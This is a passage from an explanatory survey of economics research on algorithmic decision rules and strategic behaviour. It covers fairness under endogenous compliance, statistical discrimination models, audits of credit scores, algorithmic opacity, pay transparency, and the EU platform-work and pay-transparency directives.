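The most accurate rule rewards very low scores. The designer deliberately makes a few mistakes, but compliance becomes so rare that rejecting almost everyone is nearly always correct. Penn and Patty prove that the best rule in this model always has a single cut-off, though the designer may reward scores either above or below it. This extends a result from Penn's *Optimal classification with endogenous behavior* (2025).

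Aiming for accuracy can raise compliance in one group and lower it in another. Suppose a second group differs only in that its average cost is 0, so half its members would comply anyway. The most accurate rule for that group accepts scores above about −0.6 and raises compliance to 96 percent. Using the most accurate rule for each group would widen the gap in compliance from 50 versus 16 percent to 96 versus 7 percent. Penn and Patty (2025), in *Classification algorithms and social outcomes*, warn that pursuing accuracy can worsen inequality in this way even when the data are highly accurate.

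The problem arises because a designer that seeks accuracy gets credit for correctly rejecting people who don't comply, so it can gain by discouraging compliance. Penn and Patty prove that discouraging compliance is never the best choice for a designer that cares only about whether the people it accepts have complied.

When people can also cheat, they can improve their score without becoming compliant. In one example, under the best single cut-off, 65 percent comply and everyone else cheats. Rejecting only a middle band of scores cuts cheating to 21 percent, with compliance at 63 percent. People who do nothing now have a 58 percent chance of acceptance, up from 13 percent, so many have less reason to cheat and don't. Accuracy rises by only about one percentage point, though, and the rule would be hard to defend to someone with a middling score.

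### Different stakes for the same decision

A principal can satisfy both sides of the COMPAS dispute if it can change how much people comply. In the method Penn and Patty (2026) describe in *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior*, the principal first equalises error rates, randomising some decisions if necessary. It then adjusts each group's stakes, meaning the difference in payoff between a favourable and an unfavourable decision, until both groups comply at the same rate.

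In the tax example, the authority could use the deterrent rule and raise the fine for group Y from 10 to 16.7. Evasion in Y would fall to 17 percent, the same as in X. The two groups would also have the same error rates, and a fine would be equally strong evidence of evasion in each, but members of Y would pay two thirds more for the same offence. If both groups faced the same fine, Y would have more evasion than X unless the fine was large enough to deter everyone.

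Equal stakes can sometimes achieve the same result. In one of Penn and Patty's examples, compliance costs average 0 with a standard deviation of 2 in one group, and 1 with a standard deviation of 1 in the other. A strong common reward brings compliance to 84 percent in both. If the second group's average cost is −1 instead, equal stakes can equalise compliance only by penalising it, which lowers compliance from 50 percent in the first group and 84 percent in the second to 16 percent in both. The theorem establishes what is possible when the designer knows each group's costs, and Penn and Patty don't recommend unequal stakes as a policy.

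### Beliefs that confirm themselves

In these models, incentives differ because the groups or the tests differ. *Will Affirmative-Action Policies Eliminate Negative Stereotypes?* (Coate and Loury, 1993) shows that even identical groups can face different rules when employers can't commit to a rule in advance. Workers know what it would cost them to acquire a skill. Employers see each worker's group and a noisy test result, then decide whom to promote.

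In a small version of the model, promotion is worth 10 to a worker, and the cost of acquiring the skill varies evenly from 0 to 10 across workers in both groups. Skilled workers pass the test 40 percent of the time and otherwise get an unclear result. Unskilled workers fail 80 percent of the time and otherwise get an unclear result. The employer gains 1 from promoting a skilled worker and loses 4 from promoting an unskilled one, so it promotes workers who are at least 80 percent likely to be skilled.

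| Workers with unclear results | Incentive to acquire the skill | Workers who acquire it | Skilled share of unclear results | Employer's payoff per worker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Promoted | 8 | 80% | 92% | 0.64 |
| Not promoted | 4 | 40% | 67% | 0.16 |

Both rows are stable because employers see their trust in a group, or their doubts about it, confirmed. They could therefore treat one group according to the top row and an identical group according to the bottom one. Employers lose from this as well as workers, but no single employer can fix it, because workers choose their training before they know which employer they will meet.

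Requiring employers to use one standard for both groups would equalise the incentives. Coate and Loury doubt that regulators could enforce this, since they rarely see everything an employer knows about a worker. Their version of affirmative action instead requires employers to promote the same share of each group. In the best case, both groups end up in the top row and the requirement becomes unnecessary.

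Requiring equal promotion rates can also reduce the number of people who acquire the skill. Suppose the distrusted group is a tenth of the workforce. Employers promote 84 percent of the larger group, and to match this they promote everyone in the smaller group with an unclear result and three quarters of those who fail. An unskilled member of that group now has an 80 percent chance of promotion, so the skill is worth only 2. Just 20 percent acquire it, half as many as before the policy. Employers lose 2.36 per member of the group, but they would lose more by promoting fewer people from the larger group.

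Coate and Loury call this a patronising equilibrium. In the example, the workforce would gradually reach it if employers based their beliefs on the previous cohort. The skilled share would fall from 40 percent to 27, then 22, and eventually 20. They show that this equilibrium can't arise if, for instance, the test reveals little about skill, or if the average worker would find the skill a poor investment even under the standard that gives the strongest incentive. They consider rewarding workers directly for their advancement more reliable, because this raises r without lowering the standard.

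Laboratory evidence is more encouraging than the theory. *Experimenting with Affirmative Action* (Kidd, Carlin and Pot, 2008) tested the Coate and Loury model, which treats the good and patronising outcomes as equally plausible. Participants easily reached the good outcome but invested more than the patronising one predicts, according to the working paper, *Some Experimental Evidence on the Coate and Loury Model of Affirmative Action* (Carlin, Kidd and Pot, 2007). In *Statistical Discrimination and Affirmative Action in the Lab*, Dianat, Echenique and Yariv (2018) first induced discrimination, then paid firms to hire the disadvantaged workers. Subsidies of different sizes and durations practically eliminated the discrimination. A later account of their work describes the effect as mainly short-term, so it is unclear whether the subsidies changed firms' beliefs permanently.

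### When the employer prefers to discriminate

Coate and Loury's employer would be better off without the stereotype, but the employer in Echenique and Li's *Rationally Inattentive Statistical Discrimination* (2022) can profit from one. This employer will promote one of two identical workers, Michael and Wendy. Each is productive with probability 0.8 after working hard and 0.6 otherwise. The employer sees neither effort nor productivity. It can gather any information about who is more productive, but better information takes more attention. The workers can't see how it evaluates them.

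Suppose the employer expects only Michael to work hard. In Echenique and Li's example, it then does best to promote him 98 percent of the time when he is more productive, 74 percent when they are equal and 9 percent when Wendy is more productive. Effort raises Michael's chance of promotion by 9.8 percentage points but Wendy's by only 6.5. (Echenique and Li print 8.1, but their formula gives 6.5.)

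If promotion is worth 1 and effort costs 0.095, Michael works hard and Wendy doesn't, as the employer expected. Under equal treatment, effort would add 9.3 percentage points to each worker's chance of promotion, which is too little to motivate either.

| | Employer | Michael | Wendy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michael favoured | 0.85 | 0.65 | 0.26 |
| Equal treatment, neither works hard | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

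Favouring Michael gives the employer one hard-working employee and saves them the attention needed to compare two equally promising candidates closely.

Echenique and Li prove that a quota giving both workers the same overall chance of promotion removes the discriminatory equilibrium without creating a patronising one. In the table, this quota lowers the employer's payoff by 0.10. But if effort costs only 0.08, equal treatment motivates both workers and the employer earns 0.90, so a quota that ends discrimination raises the employer's payoff.

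Discrimination disappears when evaluating workers is nearly effortless or extremely difficult, so making evaluation somewhat easier could either reduce or increase discrimination. The employer's preference for discrimination also depends on the workers competing for a single promotion. If the employer dealt with each worker separately, it would generally have one best way of evaluating both.

### Paying employers to hire a protected group

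A subsidy can work through the terms of a job as well as through promotion standards. Huang (2026), in *Screening Workers with Affirmative Action*, models an employer that gets a tax credit for hiring people from a protected group, as under the US Work Opportunity Tax Credit. Only the workers know their own production costs. Members of the protected group can prove their membership or hide it, and nobody else can fake it. Each worker's cost is fixed, so the model has hidden types but no hidden effort.

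In a version with a single job worth 10, the wages depend on which group tends to have higher costs. If costs in the unprotected group are spread evenly from 0 to 10, the employer's best wage for that group is 5. Suppose the protected group tends to have higher costs, with a share (c/10)² of its members able to do the job for c or less. The best wage for them is then 6.67, and they are willing to prove their membership to get it. The employer therefore accepts higher-cost workers from the protected group even without a credit, and a credit raises their wage further.

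Suppose the protected group tends to have lower costs, and the share of its members with a cost of at most c is √(c/10). The employer would like to pay them only 3.33, but they would hide their membership and take the other group's higher wage. When the groups are equally large, the employer does best by paying everyone 4.10. If the employer receives a credit worth 25 percent of protected workers' wages, the wage rises to about 4.75 for both groups.

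Huang uses this to explain why studies of the tax credit consistently find little visible change in employers' hiring standards and contracts. The finding could mean that the credit doesn't work, but the model also predicts little change when the protected applicants tend to have lower costs. Huang argues that lower costs are plausible at the firms that claim the credit, because their applicants have already been through heavy screening.

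Protected workers can always take the contract meant for everyone else, so the credit can't harm them through the contracts on offer. Workers in Coate and Loury's model lack this safeguard, because a lower standard changes whether they acquire the skill. A credit that led employers to lower their standards could still weaken workers' incentive to acquire the skill, but Huang's model wouldn't capture this effect because its workers' costs never change.

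## Who gains and who loses when disclosure is required?

New York City doesn't tell parents how its school-admissions algorithm combines priority rules with random lottery numbers. One reason officials give is that parents would game a published system. They may be right, but they could also use that argument to hide an algorithm that worked badly.

A rule-setter can gain from secrecy at other people's expense, as when employees work hard for a vaguely described bonus that the firm has already decided to give to others. Cofone and Strandburg (2026), in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, use this case to ask whose interests secrecy serves. They therefore reverse the usual roles, treating the public as the principal and the organisation that designs or uses the rule, here called the decision-maker, as the agent. The decision-maker's hidden action is the care it takes over the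 rule. They include private employers and lenders as decision-makers because laws such as those against discrimination give these firms duties to the public.

When outsiders can't tell how much better a decision rule could be, the decision-maker can shirk by spending too little on accuracy. It can also try to avoid only the mistakes that people would blame it for. Police forces that buy PredPol, a crime-prediction program, will complain if it misses a crime but have little reason to complain about false alarms. Cofone and Strandburg cite an analysis in which 99.4 to 99.9 percent of its predictions were false alarms, depending on the type of crime.

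Automation doesn't remove this problem, because somebody still has to choose the data and the goal. Amazon once trained a CV-screening program on its own hiring records, which reflected a bias against women, and the program reproduced that bias.

### What a rule's mistakes reveal

Cofone and Strandburg propose starting with the error profile, which shows how many people in each group the rule wrongly accepts or rejects. Suppose a lender judges 1,000 applicants from each of two groups, and half of each group deserve a loan.

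| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Deserving applicants rejected | 50 | 90 |
| Undeserving applicants accepted | 50 | 10 |
| All mistakes | 100 | 100 |

The lender is wrong about 10 percent of people in each group, but it rejects 18 percent of deserving applicants in group B and 10 percent in group A. Under the proposal, the lender would have to justify this difference. If it couldn't, regulators would presume something was wrong with the rule and could demand more information.

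The error profile also helps test the claim that disclosure would lead to gaming. Gaming turns correct rejections into wrongful acceptances. If a decision-maker already accepts many undeserving people, it evidently doesn't worry much about that kind of mistake, so its concern about gaming is suspicious. If it wrongly rejects many people, disclosure may help those people correct its mistakes. For example, a qualified woman could remove signs of her gender from her CV if she knew the program marked her down for them.

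According to Cofone and Strandburg, disclosure can cause serious gaming only if four conditions hold:

- The rule measures what it is meant to measure imperfectly.
- The disclosed information concerns features that people can change.
- Changing them costs people less than they stand to gain.
- The change improves their result without making them more deserving.

They argue that accurate rules rarely meet these conditions. A charity looking for committed staff could require five years of volunteering for ten hours a week. Few uncommitted people would do that to get a job. A single ten-hour stint would be easy to fake, but it would be a poor guide to commitment even if nobody faked it.

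The weakness of this argument is that the decision-maker measures accuracy while the rule is still secret. If all able applicants and no weak ones wore glasses, hiring people with glasses would work perfectly until the firm announced it. Cofone and Strandburg give a similar example, in which police identify gang members by watching a secret hideout, and the gang moves once it finds out. They consider such cases rare because an accurate rule usually depends on a causal link. That assumption seems less safe for a program that searches hundreds of features for any useful correlation. But people may find such a program harder to game because they can't tell which changes would help.

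They also argue that gaming is no reason to hide a very inaccurate rule, since such a rule has little accuracy to lose. The Kenyan experiment suggests otherwise, since the rule's predictions were already weak and disclosure still made them clearly less accurate. A defender of disclosure could reply that nobody should use so weak a rule to make important decisions.

### When the fear of gaming is justified

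Secrecy can benefit everyone when a useful feature is easy to fake and faking it produces nothing. In the hiring example where a qualification cost more than the job paid, publishing the rule ended hiring altogether, so a disclosure requirement would have left the firm and both kinds of applicant worse off.

Cofone and Strandburg accept that a secret rule that people could game is sometimes the best available, because a better rule would be too difficult or expensive to develop. But they don't think this justifies hiding everything about it. They would first require the decision-maker to publish its error profile and the share of each group it accepts. If these figures look suspicious, the decision-maker would have to explain them, and if the explanation is unconvincing, disclose more.

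The later disclosures can be partial. A firm could tell the public where its training data came from, whom the data covers and what the program is for. It could give only an independent auditor, a government agency or a court the details that people might exploit. In the hiring example, an auditor could check whether favoring glasses put women at a disadvantage without revealing the preference to applicants.

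But an auditor is another agent, and may go easy on a firm that pays its fees. Error profiles are also hard to measure, because a lender never learns whether the people it rejected would have repaid, and an employer never sees how rejected applicants would have performed. Cofone and Strandburg suggest reviewing a sample of cases more thoroughly, and would hold it against a decision-maker if it still can't produce an error profile.

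Even a statistic that seems harmless can reveal part of the rule. Applicants could learn how to improve their chances from acceptance rates by type of volunteering, but not from acceptance rates by sex. Published statistics should therefore use groups that people can't easily join.

### Simple rules or audited ones?

An auditor with full access may still be unable to understand a complex program. A regulator could respond by allowing only rules simple enough to read. Blattner, Nelson and Spiess (2021), in *Unpacking the Black Box*, compare this policy with allowing any rule and checking a short summary of it.

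In the main model, the regulator knows the data and the designer's aims but can't understand the whole rule. It sees only how scores vary on average with a few features, as measured by a linear regression. The regulator sets the regression coefficients on those features, and the designer then chooses the rest of the rule to serve its own aims.

Suppose a manager scores job applicants for a company. Half of the applicants have a degree and half have a gap in their career, and the two are unrelated. For the most accurate forecast of performance, the manager would start at 50 and make three adjustments:

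- add 10 for a degree, or subtract 10 without one
- subtract 6 for a gap, or add 6 without one
- add 4 if the applicant has a degree and no gap, or a gap and no degree, and otherwise subtract 4.

The company agrees with all of this except the 6, which it wants to reduce to 3 because more women than men have gaps. It can understand how a score depends on one of the two features, but not both. Each side's loss in the table is the average squared distance between the score given and the score that side would like.

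| What the company allows | Company's loss | Manager's loss |
|---|---|---|
| Scores based only on degrees | 25 | 52 |
| Any score, no audit | 9 | 0 |
| Any score, with an audit of how it treats degrees | 9 | 0 |
| Any score, with an audit of how it treats gaps | 0 | 9 |

The simple rule gives the company full control, but it discards so much information that the company and the manager would both prefer an unaudited complex rule. They already agree about degrees, so auditing degrees changes nothing. Their whole disagreement is about gaps, and an audit of gaps removes it, even though gaps affect the score less than degrees do.

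The general result has the same logic. Let f_A be the designer's preferred rule and f_P the regulator's, and write U(f) for the average squared error left over after the best linear prediction of f from the chosen features. The regulator does better with audited complex rules exactly when

U(f_A − f_P) < U(f_P),

where the left side uses the features in the audit and the right side uses those in the simple rule. The regulator should therefore insist on simplicity only if its disagreement with the designer is harder to summarise than the rule it wants. For example, suppose the company and the manager agree to adjust by 3 for gaps, but where the manager adds or subtracts 4 for the combination of degree and gap, the company wants to adjust by 2 in the opposite direction. No audit of a single feature would detect this, so the company would lose 36 with a complex score and only 13 with one based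 on degrees.

The best audit covers the features that best predict the disagreement. Many tools for explaining algorithms instead pick the features that best summarise the algorithm's overall behaviour, which in the example would be degrees.

Sometimes no restriction is necessary. A hospital and a software vendor may care about different groups of patients but agree on what makes a disease likely. A flexible program can then be accurate for every kind of patient. A simple program would have to give up accuracy for some patients to improve it for others, so requiring one would create a conflict between the hospital and the vendor.

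### Auditing credit scores

Blattner and colleagues tested both policies on about 300,000 credit records of Americans who opened a credit card in 2012. A simulated lender used 518 variables to predict whether each person would repay over the next two years, and approved everyone with a predicted chance of at least 85 percent. The regulator wanted both accurate scores and smaller differences between minority and other borrowers. Its audits covered five variables, and the simple scores used only five.

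| Credit score | Gap in approval rates (percentage points) | Gap in average predicted repayment (percentage points) | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complex, no audit | 4.6 | 10.1 | 0.093 |
| Complex, general audit | 0.9 | 4.6 | 0.103 |
| Complex, targeted audit | 0.04 | 4.0 | 0.103 |
| Simple, weights chosen by lender | 1.8 | 6.2 | 0.110 |
| Simple, weights chosen by regulator | 1.0 | 3.5 | 0.114 |

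The targeted audit almost eliminated the gap in approvals but raised the lender's error by 10 percent. The simple scores raised the error by 18 and 22 percent and left larger gaps in approvals. However, the gap in average predicted repayment was slightly smaller under the regulator's simple score than under the targeted audit.

The case for targeting is weaker in a second application, where the regulator cares only about accuracy in a recession. Blattner and colleagues assumed that 50,000 people whose card applications had recently been rejected would all default in a recession and all repay otherwise. Either audit cut the lender's error in a recession from 0.178 to about 0.156, close to the 0.151 of the regulator's ideal score, so choosing the audit's variables to match the disagreement made almost no difference.

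They describe audited complex scores as better for both sides than simple ones. In the recession application, that is true if the regulator chooses the simple score's weights. But if the lender could choose them, it would prefer the simple score. The lender puts 80 percent of its weight on normal times, and with that weighting the published errors average 0.123 under the simple score it would choose and 0.131 under the targeted audit.

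The regulator also has to know where it disagrees with the lender. An audit designed to find racial disparities could miss a lender that was taking too much risk. The simulation can't show how borrowers would react to a disclosed score, because it uses past records. This limitation matters less than it did in Kenya, since only the regulator would see the summary.

### When workers learn what colleagues earn

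Pay transparency laws often aim to help workers by letting them find out if a colleague earns more. Cullen and Pakzad-Hurson (2023), in *Equilibrium Effects of Pay Transparency*, show that employers' response can lower average pay.

Suppose ten workers each produce 20 an hour and earn 12. One of them threatens to leave unless the firm pays her 15. If pay is secret, the firm agrees, because it would still make 5 an hour from her work and would make nothing if she left. If pay is public, the other nine will also demand 15. Agreeing would then leave the firm with 10 × 5 = 50 an hour, while losing her would leave it with 9 × 8 = 72, so it refuses. She can predict this, so if she was bluffing, she stays at 12. Pay is then more equal than it would be under secrecy, because nobody gets the raise.

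Publishing pay therefore commits the firm to bargaining hard, but the firm then loses the worker if she really does have an offer of 15 elsewhere. The effect should be small where individual workers have little bargaining power, since they couldn't have won a large raise under secrecy either.

Cullen and Pakzad-Hurson tested these predictions using US state laws that protect private-sector workers' right to discuss their pay with colleagues. They compared how wages changed around the time each state introduced its law. Wages fell by about 2 percent overall, and fell least where workers had little individual bargaining power. This difference supports the bargaining explanation, because a general downturn in the states that passed the laws would not obviously produce it. The comparison still depends on the assumption that, without the laws, wages in those states would have followed the same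 path as elsewhere.

An earlier version, *Equilibrium Effects of Pay Transparency in a Simple Labor Market* (Pakzad-Hurson and Cullen, 2019), used data from online markets for temporary, low-skill jobs. Wages were again lower and more equal under transparency. Employers hired more, and in an online field experiment their profits rose by 27 percent. Workers who get a job only because of transparency may gain from it, so the fall in wages doesn't measure the effect on all workers.

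In the team model of Halac and colleagues, publishing contracts makes pay less equal among identical workers. The firm in that model sets bonuses to guarantee effort, whereas the workers here bargain over a wage.

### Four kinds of disclosure

A law can require a principal to reveal its decision rule, a person's own outcome, other people's outcomes or aggregate results, and each kind of disclosure affects behaviour differently.

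Disclosure matters most in the models of studying, gaming and screening, where revealing the rule changes what people work on. Even a partial description can be enough, since a student who knows that the test counts for more than homework may not need the exact weights. But if a loan has a strict cut-off, a rough description could lead applicants to aim just short of it.

Telling people their own outcome before they act would remove the firm's gain in Haupt and Hitzig's model but change nothing in Halac and colleagues' model, where workers already know their own bonuses. Telling them only afterwards, as when a lender explains a refusal, can affect only what they do next.

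Other people's outcomes matter when workers bargain or depend on each other's effort. They also matter to the loan applicants in Ghalme and colleagues' paper, who try to infer a secret rule from their friends' results. Aggregate results mainly help outsiders check the decision-maker, as in Cofone and Strandburg's proposal.

Two European Union directives combine these kinds of disclosure. The Platform Work Directive (2024/2831) covers companies that organise work through apps or websites, such as ride-hailing platforms, and the Pay Transparency Directive (2023/970) covers employers generally.

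| What people learn about | Platform Work Directive | Pay Transparency Directive |
|---|---|---|
| The rule | The main factors in automated decisions and their relative importance | The criteria for setting pay |
| Their own outcome | An explanation of automated decisions, with written reasons for serious ones such as closing an account | Their own pay level and, for job applicants, the starting pay or its range |
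| Other people's outcomes | Channels through which workers can contact each other | A right to reveal one's own pay in order to enforce equal pay |
| Aggregate results | Regular evaluations of how automated decisions affect workers | Average pay by sex for equivalent work, and reports on the gender pay gap from employers with at least 100 workers |

Member states had to write the pay directive into national law by 7 June 2026 and the platform directive by 2 December 2026. The exact duties depend on each country's law. The first reports on the gender pay gap are due in June 2027 from employers with at least 150 workers, and in 2031 from those with 100 to 149.

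Under the platform directive, Haupt and Hitzig's drivers would learn the main factors behind fares and how much each one matters, so they would be less likely to mistake the local average for their own rate. But the directive doesn't require platforms to publish the full formula, so some drivers may still misjudge what they will earn.

The pay directive gives workers averages for their category, not their colleagues' individual salaries. In the bargaining example, this would weaken the firm's reason to refuse a raise. Raising one worker's pay from 12 to 15 would lift the average only to 12.3, which would give the other nine much less to bargain with than knowing that a colleague earns 15.

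In a small team, an average can reveal much more. If the three workers in Halac and colleagues' example learned before starting that their average bonus was 3.43, they could infer that nobody had received one of the large bonuses that guarantee effort. All three might then shirk, as if they had seen each other's contracts.
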